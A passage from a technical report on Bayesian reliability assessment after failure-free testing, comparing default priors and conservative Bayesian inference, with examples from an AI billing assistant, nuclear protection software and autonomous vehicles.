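The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes suggested it and Laplace used it in 1774. A textbook chapter, *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, raises the old objection that someone who knows nothing about x presumably knows nothing about any function of x either, yet a distribution that is flat for x is not flat for its logarithm. The uniform prior is a strong assumption for someone who claims to know nothing about x, because it puts 90% of its probability on failure rates above 10% and only a millionth on rates below 1 in a million.

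The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), comes from a rule designed to meet this objection. Harold Jeffreys made the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well a trial distinguishes x from nearby values. For trials that either pass or fail, the Fisher information is 1/(x(1 − x)), so the density is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)). The rule gives the same beliefs about x whether it is applied to x, its logarithm or its square. The density rises without limit as x approaches zero, but the total probability is finite.

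Kerman proposes Beta(⅓, ⅓) and calls it neutral, because it divides the posterior probability almost evenly above and below the observed failure frequency. With one failure in 40 trials, it gives a 51% probability that the failure probability x is above 1/40. The Jeffreys prior gives 57% and the uniform prior 73%. But with no failures, the observed frequency is zero and every possible x lies above it, so Kerman's main reason for choosing this prior does not apply.

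A log-uniform prior gives the same probability to each factor of ten, so x is as likely to be between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The prior needs a minimum value for x, and the table shows two choices for the million clean requests.

| Prior | Before the record: if x is below 1 in a million, the chance that it is below 1 in 10 million | 95% limit on x, times n | After the record: the chance that x is below 1 in 10 million |
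|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 10% | 3.00 | 10% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 32% | 1.92 | 35% |
| Kerman's, Beta(⅓, ⅓) | 46% | 1.47 | 51% |
| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a billion | 67% | 0.79 | 71% |
| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a trillion | 83% | 0.43 | 86% |

The limits differ by a factor of seven. The posterior confidence in a bound of 1 in 10 million ranges from 10% to 86%, so one assessor would reject the claim and another might be close to accepting it. The two columns of percentages nearly agree in every row because the record removes most of the probability above 1 in a million and hardly changes how the probability is distributed below that. Before seeing the record, the assessor who ends up 86% confident in the 1 in 10 million bound was 83% confident in it on the assumption that x was below 1 in a million.

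The uniform prior's odd weighting towards failure rates above 10% has no effect on these figures. A prior spread evenly between 0 and 1 in 1,000 would give the same limit after a million clean requests, because that record rules out higher rates. The limit still depends on the assumption that x is spread evenly near zero, which makes each tenfold range of x only a tenth as likely as the range above it.

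### The Haldane prior and the possibility of perfection

The parameter a measures how many failures the prior is equivalent to, so an assessor who wants only the data to determine the result might set both a and d to zero. This gives the Haldane prior, named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, with density proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)). The density integrates to infinity, so it is not a probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper but sometimes use it anyway, because the posterior can still be a proper distribution. With the Haldane prior, the posterior is proper only if the data include at least one failure and one success.

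Under the Haldane prior, the posterior density for the failure probability x after n clean trials is proportional to (1 − x)^(n−1)/x. Near zero, this gives the same weight to the range from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million as to the range from 1 in a trillion to 1 in a billion. There are infinitely many such ranges above zero, so the total weight is infinite and no 95% limit exists. With one failure in n trials, the posterior would instead be Beta(1, n − 1), which does have a 95% limit. This is almost the same as the Beta(1, n + 1) that the uniform prior gives after no failures. Using the uniform prior on a clean record therefore leads to nearly the same conclusion as using the Haldane prior after one failure.

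A log-uniform prior with a lowest value avoids the infinite total, but the answer then depends on that value. In the table, moving it from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion almost halves the 95% limit. An assessor could not choose between the two by testing a million requests, because either value of x would almost certainly produce a clean record, so the assessor needs some other reason for the choice. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, suggest that an automated vehicle's death rate cannot be below 1 in 10¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or engine can fail on a highway however good the software is.

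An assessor may also think it possible that x is exactly zero because the assistant has no fault that could cause a serious error. The prior then has a point mass at zero, a lump of probability on that single value. Suppose the assessor gives this a 1% chance. A perfect assistant was certain to produce a clean record, so the posterior odds of perfection are the prior odds divided by the average chance of the record if the assistant is imperfect. That average depends heavily on how the remaining 99% is distributed:

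- With a uniform distribution it is about 1 in a million, so the probability of perfection rises from 1% to 99.99%.
- With a Jeffreys distribution it is about 1 in 1,800, and the probability rises to 95%.
- With a log-uniform distribution down to 1 in a billion it is 0.31, and the probability rises only to 3.2%.

The uniform prior gave the most cautious answer in the table, but it gives the least cautious one when combined with a small chance of perfection. An imperfect assistant with a typical failure rate under that prior would have failed almost immediately, so perfection seems a much better explanation of the record. Even if the 99% were spread evenly over failure rates between 0 and 1 in 1,000, the probability of perfection would rise to 91%. A single serious error would reduce it to zero in every case.

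### From a clean past to the next run

Users of the assistant are more interested in its future errors than in x itself. The chance that the next request fails is the average of x over the posterior. For the uniform prior that is the mean of Beta(1, n + 1), or 1/(n + 2), so the chance of success is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After a million clean requests, it gives a chance of only about 1 in a million that the next one fails. For the one after that, assuming the next is also clean, n goes up by one and the chance of success is (n + 2)/(n + 3). The chance of m clean requests in a row is the product of m such fractions, in which every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it:

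(n + 1)/(n + 2) · (n + 2)/(n + 3) · … · (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is just over one half, so after a million failure-free requests, the chance of a million more is about even. If the assessor knew that x was exactly 1 in a million, the chance would be 37%. Uncertainty about x raises the chance because x might be much smaller.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the corresponding result for software that runs continuously. Their observer starts in "complete ignorance", which they represent by a flat prior over all possible failure rates λ. After t₀ hours without failure, the posterior density is t₀ · e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that density gives

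t₀/(t₀ + t),

which is exactly one half when t = t₀. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure would have to see a billion hours first.

The rule of succession also shows that a developer's past successes establish little on their own. Littlewood and Strigini apply it to a development method that has met its reliability target in all its past projects. After ten successes, with no other knowledge, the chance that the next project misses its target is still 1 in 12.

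The even chance depends on the flat prior. For any Beta prior and a large n, the chance of m further clean trials is approximately

(n/(n + m))^a.

With the Jeffreys prior, a is ½ and the chance of matching the past record is the square root of one half, or 71%. Kerman's prior gives 79%, and the two log-uniform priors in the table, which do not follow this formula, give 89% and 95%. An assessor who wants to be 95% sure can forecast much less far ahead. After a million failure-free requests, the forecast covers only about the next 53,000 with the uniform prior and the next 108,000 with the Jeffreys prior.

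Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is unrealistic and also consider an observer with real prior beliefs who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software has an even chance of running for a million more. They find priors that lead to this conclusion among the gamma distributions, the counterpart of Beta distributions for continuous failure rates. Before the test starts, the observer must already give the software a 46% chance of surviving a million hours in one example, and a 49.9% chance in another. They conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after such a short test must have believed in it from the beginning.

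This holds for an observer who expected the software to pass the test. For any prior, the chance of another million hours after a clean test is

P(surviving 1,001,000 hours) / P(surviving 1,000 hours),

with both probabilities taken before the test. If the observer was sure that the software would pass, the first probability must already be 50%. If the observer gave it only an even chance of passing, 25% is enough. A test can double confidence in long survival only if the observer thought the system at least as likely to fail the test as to pass it. Short tests of mature software rarely meet that condition.

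The rule of three puts an upper limit of three on the average number of failures in n trials, but the actual number can exceed the average by chance. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise the idea that three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. With the uniform prior, the chance of at most three failures in the next million requests is 94%, so the limit must be raised to four to exceed 95%.

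### Which prior should be the default?

Because the answer depends strongly on the prior, statisticians have argued for decades about which one to use when an assessor has seen no failures and wants to add as little opinion as possible. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen have argued most persistently for the uniform prior, which they call the Bayes-Laplace prior. They find that among common default priors, only the uniform prior and Arnold Zellner's, which is also nearly flat close to zero, agree with the rule of three. An assessor who uses either can therefore say there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the rule's limit, and can also rely on the rule's classical guarantee.

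Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen object to the alternatives because of how their densities behave near zero. Kerman reports that they criticised priors with a parameter below 1, and especially close to 0, for influencing the posterior too much. *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) deals specifically with the case of zero events. To take an extreme example, an assessor who starts with Beta(0.01, 0.01) and sees one clean request will be 93% sure that x is below 1 in 1,000. Nobody could learn that much from one request, so the confidence must come from the prior. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) makes a similar case for trials with more than two outcomes, such as requests to an assistant that can fail in several ways, some of which nobody has seen yet.

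Supporters of the Jeffreys prior can reply that the uniform prior's caution comes from an arbitrary choice of scale. The uniform prior makes each further tenfold improvement ten times less likely. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude, as safety engineers do when they compare targets of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, has no reason to assume this. The Jeffreys prior weakens that assumption, and the rule used to derive it does not depend on the scale. It is also far less extreme than Beta(0.01, 0.01).

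Default priors can be compared by their coverage, the share of repeated uses in which the limit is at or above the true x. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) reviews default priors for reliability data with coverage as a main criterion. If x is just above the uniform prior's limit of 3/n, a system has a 5% chance of a clean record, so the limit is too low 5% of the time. If x is just above the Jeffreys limit of 1.92/n, the chance of a clean record is 15%, and coverage drops to 85%. For values just below 1.92/n the Jeffreys limit is never too low, so its coverage is sometimes above the nominal 95% and sometimes below it. When x is just above the limits from the log-uniform priors, those limits are too low 45% and 65% of the time. By this standard, the uniform prior is the safest of the priors in the table for an assessor who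 has nothing but the record.

The uniform prior is not neutral, nor is it the most cautious prior possible. Winkler and colleagues quote an earlier description of it as the "most conservative prior in this context", but that description comes from work that considered only Beta priors with a = 1. An assessor who doubts that any such assistant could be nearly free of serious errors might choose Beta(2, 1), which makes very small values of x even less likely and gives a limit of 4.7/n.

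Winkler and colleagues argue that looking for a default prior is a mistake when there are no failures. They calculate the 95% limit for the 167 patients given the new contrast agent, using symmetric priors from Beta(1, 1) down towards Beta(0, 0). The limit falls from 1.8% towards zero across these priors, so they see no basis for calling any of the analyses objective. Every symmetric prior also puts half its probability on risks above 50%, which no doctor would believe about a contrast agent. They recommend that assessors use what they know and report the whole posterior distribution instead of one deliberately pessimistic number.

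Laplace seems to have seen the same point. When he applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises, it gave odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds would be far greater for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Someone who has inspected an assistant's safeguards and knows how similar systems have performed also has relevant knowledge, which the uniform prior leaves out.

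Winkler and colleagues illustrate an openly stated prior for the new contrast agent. They set the prior mean at 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and suppose that the assessor is 95% sure the new risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both statements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit. When they keep the prior mean at 0.15% and vary the prior's strength, the limit changes considerably but never exceeds 0.4%.

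The example also shows how an assessment can go wrong because of a part of the prior that the assessor never stated. A clean record with 167 patients had a 78% chance of occurring even if the new agent was no safer than the old, yet it cuts the expected risk to a seventh of its starting value. The prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), has a median of about 1 in 700 million, so under it the new agent is more likely than not to be practically harmless. Nearly all of the prior mean comes from the small remaining chance of a high risk, and 167 clean patients are enough to remove much of that chance. With the same prior mean but a = 1, the expected risk after the same record would be 0.12%.

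A doctor who agreed with the two stated figures might well reject a median of 1 in 700 million. Winkler and colleagues ask for careful assessment and don't insist on Beta priors, so the example doesn't refute their general advice. But it does show that a Beta prior fitted to two honestly stated figures can imply a strong belief about very small risks that nobody meant to express. Zhao and colleagues make this objection to complete priors in general, arguing that people who choose a distribution because it looks plausible or simplifies the mathematics add assumptions they cannot justify. Those assumptions may be harmless when the data dominate, but with few or no failures the conclusions are highly sensitive to them.

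Tian and colleagues take a middle position, which works well for the problems they study. They find that in many applications engineers need a prior that adds little information, so that they can defend it easily, but often have solid knowledge about one part of the model. In one example, three of 1,940 naval rocket motors failed catastrophically at launch. From the data alone, the confidence interval for the share that would fail within 20 years of manufacture ran from 2.3% to 99.99%, and the data suggested that the risk of failure rose with age far more steeply than engineers usually see. Tian and colleagues use engineers' knowledge of how steeply this risk usually rises to set the prior for the ageing parameter, and use a default or weakly informative prior for the rest. This division isn't possible with a failure-free record of pass-or-fail trials, because x is the only parameter and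 the claim is about x.

*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) describes a method in which the assessor asks an expert only whether certain borderline priors are plausible, rather than asking for a full prior. Suppose the billing assistant's developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that x is below 1 in a million. Among Beta priors with a small d, the record supports this claim only if a is at most about 0.19. Under the borderline prior, an x below 1 in a million has a 65% chance of also being below 1 in 10 million. If the expert thinks that figure is clearly too high, the record does not support the claim, and nobody needs to settle on an exact value of a. This still assumes that the expert's beliefs follow a Beta distribution, whereas conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that agrees with what the expert has said.

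## What can be claimed when only part of the prior can be defended?

Before a system goes into use, an assessor can often defend one statement about its failure probability x but not a whole distribution. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone who is 80% confident, from experience with similar projects, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This person may not know how the 80% is spread between zero and 1 in 1,000, or how the other 20% is spread above it. A Beta prior uses a formula to set both spreads, and when the record is failure-free, that choice can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) assumes neither spread and calculates the worst result consistent with the statement the assessor can defend.

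In the simplest case, the assessor names an engineering goal ε, the failure probability that the developers aimed for, and a prior confidence θ that they achieved it:

P(x ≤ ε) = θ.

After n trials without a failure, the assessor wants to claim that x is at most b, where b is normally a less demanding figure than ε. Infinitely many priors satisfy the statement about ε, and Bayes' theorem turns each of them into a posterior confidence in b. CBI looks for the lowest:

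minimise P(x ≤ b given n clean trials) over all priors with P(x ≤ ε) = θ.

Anyone who accepts the statement and the model of independent trials must have at least this much confidence in the claim, whatever else they believe about the system.

### From robust Bayesian analysis to CBI

Statisticians searched through sets of priors long before anyone applied the idea to software. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) studied an analyst who mostly trusts one prior but allows for a small share of another, unknown distribution mixed into it. The ε in the title is the size of that share, not an engineering goal. They worked out the range of posterior probabilities such mixtures can produce. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

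Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) brought this kind of search to software safety in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. They were prompted partly by the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The plant's safety case originally required its protection software to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. Bishop and colleagues recall people arguing, roughly, that since they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, it was cautious enough to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. They wanted to know whether such reasoning could ever be sound.

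Their first results were about the average failure probability. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proved the corresponding theorem for confidence in a bound and applied it to automated vehicles. The group's 2020 paper extended the work.

CBI uses the same mathematics as robust Bayesian analysis for a different purpose. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that a robust analysis computes the highest and lowest posterior probabilities and examines the gap between them. If the gap is small, what the analyst doesn't know about the prior hardly matters. A conservative assessor considers only the less favourable value and decides whether it is acceptable.

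The robust analyst and the conservative assessor can react differently to the same numbers. If the defended part of the prior is a statement of the form P(x ≤ ε) = θ, the favourable end of the range is always 100%, because the doubtful systems might all have failure rates between ε and b. If the unfavourable end is 95%, both will be satisfied. If it is 60%, the robust analyst reports that the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a conservative assessor who requires 95% rejects the claim.

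### The worst prior for a claimed bound

The proof for a failure-free record is short. Divide the prior probability into three parts: θ for values of x up to ε, an unknown amount β for values between ε and b, and the remaining 1 − θ − β for values above b. After the record, the odds in favour of the claim are

(weight of values up to b) / (weight of values above b),

where each piece of prior probability has a weight equal to its size times (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance of a clean record at that value of x.

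Since (1 − x)ⁿ falls as x rises, the part up to ε weighs least when all of it sits exactly at ε, where it weighs θ(1 − ε)ⁿ. The part between ε and b can only help the claim, so the worst case has β = 0 and moves that probability above b. The part above b then has size 1 − θ, and it weighs most when it sits as close to b as possible, where its weight approaches (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ. The odds therefore cannot be lower than

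θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [(1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ],

and converting odds to a probability gives the guaranteed posterior confidence:

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The worst-case prior thus has only two points, with probability θ on a system that only just meets its goal and 1 − θ on a system that only just misses the claimed bound b. These two kinds of system are the hardest to tell apart using a failure-free record. The second point must lie slightly above b, because a system exactly at b would satisfy the claim. Priors can therefore come as close as we like to this c without reaching it.

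The published proof is longer because it also covers records with failures. Zhao and colleagues first show that any prior can be replaced by a three-point prior with the same posterior confidence. They then show that removing the middle point makes the result worse, and finally where the other two points must go. They also include a lower limit on x, which doesn't affect the answer when there are no failures.

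The three assessors of the billing assistant at the start of the report used priors of this kind, with x either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 2,500. After 10,000 clean requests, their confidence in the lower value rose from 50%, 10% and 1% to 98%, 85% and 33%. Their priors are also the worst-case priors for the claim that x is below 1 in 2,500, with a goal of 1 in 100,000. Any assessor who starts with 50%, 10% or 1% confidence in the goal will therefore have at least 98%, 85% or 33% confidence in the claim after the same 10,000 requests, whatever other values of x they consider possible.

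### How much testing prior confidence saves

To find the length of test that a claim needs, write the result in odds form:

c/(1 − c) = [θ/(1 − θ)] · [(1 − ε)/(1 − b)]ⁿ.

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = ln[(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − θ)/θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − b)].

For small failure probabilities the denominator is very nearly b − ε, so

n ≈ ln[(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (b − ε).

The numerator measures how far the odds have to move, from θ/(1 − θ) before the test to c/(1 − c) after it. The denominator is the difference between the two failure rates that the record is used to distinguish.

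Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human death rate used in the RAND study, 1.09 per 100 million miles, so b = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Their imagined company aims for vehicles 100 times safer, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose that evidence from before the road test supports 90% confidence in this goal. For 95% posterior confidence that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers, the odds must rise from 9 to 19, and

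n ≈ ln(19/9) / (1.0791 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles without a death.

The classical calculation requires 275 million miles. With only 10% prior confidence, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 19, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need a little over three years in the first case, almost 22 in the second, and 12.5 for the classical test.

People may find it odd that a method called conservative can ask for a quarter of the classical distance. The classical test gives no credit for anything known beforehand, whereas CBI gives credit for θ and for nothing else. At θ = 50%, it needs 273 million miles, almost exactly the classical figure. If ε is tiny compared with b, the two distances are equal when

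θ = c/(1 + c),

which is 48.7% for c = 95%. With the vehicle figures, the break-even point is 49.5%. So an assessor who thinks it slightly more likely than not that the fleet has reached a goal 100 times better than human drivers can already justify a shorter test than RAND's.

The break-even point is near one half only when the goal is far below the claimed bound. The table shows the death-free distance needed to make the same claim when the company has a more modest goal.

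| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Goal: 100 times safer than human drivers | Goal: twice as safe | Goal: 10% fewer deaths per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million miles | 943 million | 4,717 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 540 million | 2,701 million |
| 75% | 171 million | 339 million | 1,693 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 137 million | 686 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because an assessor who is already 95% sure that the fleet meets a stricter goal doesn't need a test to be 95% sure that it meets the bound. In the middle column, the assessor needs about 81% prior confidence to match the classical distance. In the right-hand column, even with 90% prior confidence, the fleet must drive two and a half times RAND's mileage, because it takes a very long record to distinguish a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers from one that is slightly worse than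 they are.

Making the goal more ambitious, however, soon has little effect on the required distance. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 times safer than human drivers, with θ still at 90%, would shorten the distance by less than 1%. The assessor may do better to defend a less ambitious goal, which is easier to believe in. For example, 93% confidence that the fleet is ten times safer than human drivers reduces the distance to 36 million miles, about half of what 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement requires.

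Zhao and colleagues also consider vehicles for industrial or agricultural use in restricted areas, where a bound of 1 failure in 1,000 miles might be acceptable. With a goal of 1 in 10,000 and 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets it, about 830 miles without a failure are enough for 95% confidence in the bound, compared with 2,995 for the classical test. Many AI services could collect a record of that size within days, but defending the 90% prior confidence would be much harder.

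### Claims stricter than the goal

In the formula, n grows without limit as b approaches ε, and for any bound stricter than the goal, CBI gives a posterior confidence of zero. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the billing assistant fails on at most 1 in 100,000 requests. They then see a billion requests without a serious error and want to claim a rate below 1 in a million. One prior that fits their statement puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% above it. That prior gives zero probability to a rate below 1 in a million, and updating with Bayes' theorem keeps it at zero no matter how many requests succeed.

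This is hard to accept at first, because an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would average 10,000 errors in a billion requests. Any reasonable person who saw none would give up that prior. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the method is "too conservative" in this respect, since most experts, if asked, would say they give some probability to every part of the range below ε.

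Bishop and colleagues suggest that the expert could state in advance a second, stricter value and the probability of meeting it. They doubt that this will work well in practice, because experts are poor at judging the extreme tails of distributions. They think experts would find it easier to give a probability that the system contains no faults, based for instance on its simple function and formally verified design.

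In their calculations, an expert who is 99% sure that x is at most 1 in 2,000 sees 1,000 failure-free demands. The worst-case average failure probability is then 0.000504, slightly above the goal, and further failure-free demands can never bring it below 0.0005. If the expert can also defend a 50% chance that the system has no faults, the worst case falls to 0.000189, or about 1 in 5,300. With a 90% chance of no faults, it falls to 0.000032, or about 1 in 31,000.

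### Each question has its own worst case

Those figures give the posterior mean of x, the chance that the next demand fails. An engineer can use this number directly in the calculation for a larger system, such as the nuclear plant around the protection software. Here CBI uses the prior that makes the mean as high as possible.

Before any testing, the worst prior puts θ at ε and the remaining 1 − θ at x = 1, a system that always fails. The mean is then

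εθ + (1 − θ),

so the expert's doubt counts in full. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert who wants to use 1 in 1,000 as the failure probability, on the strength of a belief in 1 in 10,000, would need 99.91% confidence in that belief. Without operating evidence, then, the argument heard at Sizewell requires a level of certainty that few experts could justify.

A single clean demand rules out a system that always fails, and from then on the second point, which I will write as z, has to compromise. A high z does more damage to the mean, but a system with a high z would probably have failed during the test. The worst z maximises

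[εθ(1 − ε)ⁿ + z(1 − θ)(1 − z)ⁿ] / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)ⁿ].

The case ε = 0, where θ is the probability that the system has no faults, is easy to work out. Write z as u/n. When n is large, (1 − z)ⁿ is close to e^(−u), and setting the derivative to zero gives

u = 1 + ((1 − θ)/θ) · e^(−u),

with a worst-case mean of (u − 1)/n. For θ = 0.9, the solution is u = 1.039. The second point therefore sits just above 1/n, and the worst-case mean is about 0.04/n. Bishop and colleagues' own table agrees, with 0.000391 after 100 clean demands and 0.000039 after 1,000. For comparison, the uniform prior gives a mean of about 1/n, so an assessor with 90% confidence in perfection can guarantee a figure 25 times lower. With 10% confidence the worst-case mean is 1.1/n, roughly the same as under the uniform prior.

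Operating evidence also quickly lowers the worst-case mean in the Sizewell argument. For an expert who is 90% confident that x is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst-case mean starts at about 10% and falls to 1 in 1,000 after roughly 44 failure-free demands. But those 44 demands raise the guaranteed confidence that x is below 1 in 1,000 only from 90% to 90.4%, and reaching 95% takes 830. The mean improves quickly because a few dozen successes make very high failure rates unlikely, but they provide almost no information about whether x is slightly above or slightly below 1 in 1,000.

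The second point of the prior is at b for one question and near 1/n for the other, so Bishop and colleagues warn against assuming that the most cautious prior for one measure is also cautious for the next. Zhao and colleagues add that the error always goes in the dangerous direction. The worst prior for one question is just one of the many priors that fit the stated belief, so if an assessor uses it for another question, the answer either equals the true worst case or is more favourable.

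The vehicle example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an assessor has 90% prior confidence that the fleet meets the hundredfold goal, and the fleet has driven only 1 million miles without a death. The guaranteed confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers is 90.1%. But the worst prior for the mean puts its second point near 1 death per million miles, and a fleet that dangerous would often have had a death by now, so an assessor who used this prior would report 96.2% confidence and might accept the fleet 68 million miles too early. After about 96 million miles without a death, the second point drops below the human death rate, and the assessor would report 100%.

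The opposite mistake, calculating the mean from the prior that is worst for the bound, is worse in this example. After the same million miles, that prior gives a mean of 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles, about a ninth of the human rate. The worst-case mean is 3.9, more than three times the human rate. The prior for the bound places the doubtful 10% just above the human rate, so it leaves out the possibility of a very dangerous fleet.

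### When the assessor can defend several statements

Some assessors can say more than P(x ≤ ε) = θ. They might divide the range of x into several intervals and give each one a probability. The earlier proof extends directly to confidence in a bound b. Probability in each interval below b moves to that interval's upper end, and probability in each interval above b moves to that interval's lower end. If b falls inside an interval, the probability there moves to just above b.

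Salako and Muhammad solve the corresponding problem for the chance that the next m demands all succeed. They find the same pattern, except that the probabilities gather around a point y that the assessor has to calculate. Every interval below y has its probability at its upper end, every interval above y has it at its lower end, and the interval containing y has it at y itself. If φ is the worst-case chance of m further successes after n clean demands, then y must satisfy

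φ = (1 − y)^m · (n + m)/n.

An assessor tries a value of y, places the probabilities accordingly and calculates the chance of m successes, then adjusts y until the two sides of the equation are equal. Salako and Muhammad prove that there is exactly one solution. It gives the most damaging failure rate, which is low enough for the system to have achieved its failure-free record but high enough to make failure in the next m demands a real risk.

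Salako and Muhammad compare this worst case with the uniform prior. After 4,602 clean demands, the uniform prior gives a 99% chance that the next 46 demands succeed, a 90% chance for the next 500 and an 82% chance for the next 1,000. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals. The first dividing point is 1 in a million, and the second is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 100,000, depending on the version.

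| Second dividing point | 46 more successes (99.0%) | 500 more (90.2%) | 1,000 more (82.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full uniform prior | 4,602 clean demands | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,861 | 49,322 | 51,882 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 39,294 | 41,140 | 43,119 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40,440 | 42,247 | 44,174 |

The same claims need 8 to 12 times as much evidence if the assessor doesn't rely on how the uniform prior spreads its probability within each interval. The first CBI row shows why most clearly. The uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability on failure rates above 1 in 10,000, mostly on rates so high that a few dozen demands would expose them. The worst-case prior for the 46-demand claim puts that 99.99% at about 1 in 4,200. A system with this failure rate often survives several thousand demands, so it takes nearly 47,000 failure-free demands to make this rate sufficiently unlikely.

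CBI requires ten times as much testing in this comparison, but that result doesn't hold generally, because the assessor starts out very pessimistic, with only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. Nobody would submit safety-critical software for approval with so little confidence in it. Salako and Muhammad chose these probabilities to match the uniform prior, and the tenfold difference shows how much the result from that prior depends on details that an assessor may never have meant to assert.

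Salako and Muhammad show that as the intervals become narrower, the worst case approaches the result of ordinary Bayesian inference with the full prior. If the assessor with dividing points at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 adds one at 1 in 1,000, and accepts the uniform prior's 99.9% probability that x is above it, the requirement for the 46-demand claim falls from 46,861 clean demands to about 13,000. The added belief is more pessimistic, yet it shortens the test because it moves almost all the doubt to failure rates that the test can easily rule out. The uniform prior made a small chance of perfection look convincing in much the same way. An assessor who wants the shorter test has to defend the added belief.

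### Does it matter that nobody believes the worst-case prior?

Salako and Muhammad defend basing a decision on a worst-case prior that allows a fleet's death rate only two possible values, though no engineer believes the rate is so restricted. They argue that the stated constraints fully express the assessor's beliefs. The worst-case prior only shows how unfavourable an answer those constraints allow.

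This reply is sufficient for a lower limit on confidence. An engineer can check that a bridge will carry its heaviest permitted load in the least favourable position without believing that traffic will ever line up that way. Likewise, the 95% after 69 million miles holds for every smooth and plausible prior with 90% of its probability at or below the goal, as well as for the implausible two-point prior. The reply also explains why the second point for the posterior mean can move as the record grows, which would be incoherent if the prior described one person's belief. Each length of record has its own worst case, and the resulting limits all hold for a person with any single fixed prior that fits the constraints.

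But the lower limit can be far below the assessor's actual confidence, which may lead to a bad decision. A regulator who rejects a claim because the guaranteed confidence is 60% could be keeping a safe system out of use. The assessor still learns from the result that the stated beliefs do not support the claim without some further belief. Salako and Muhammad defend even a worst-case answer of zero in this way, as a sign that the evidence is too weak to exclude a very unfavourable possibility.

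Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that Bayesian answers can be brittle when the analyst has only finite information and calculates the worst priors for the observed data. They also find that constraints strong enough to make the answer robust can make it impossible to learn from the data.

CBI does calculate its worst priors from the observed record, and for bounds stricter than ε its answer is completely brittle. The posterior confidence can be anything from 0% to 100% depending on the prior, however long the record. For a bound b above ε, the problem is milder because CBI varies only the prior and keeps the model of independent trials fixed. Under that model, a system with failure probability ε is more likely to produce a failure-free record than one with a failure probability above b. The factor by which it is more likely grows with every trial,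 so the guaranteed confidence rises towards 100%. This guarantee would weaken if the assessor also doubted that the trials were independent.

CBI is also conservative only about the parts of the prior that the assessor leaves unspecified, and it assumes that θ is correct. The guaranteed confidence in b rises with θ, so the assessor need only defend "at least 90%" instead of exactly 90%, but a figure that is too high makes the result too optimistic. If the assessor of the vehicle fleet claimed 90% when the evidence supported only 80%, the guaranteed confidence after 69 million death-free miles would be 89% instead of 95%. If the evidence supported only 50%, it would be 68%.

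## Can a safe past justify confidence in a limited future?

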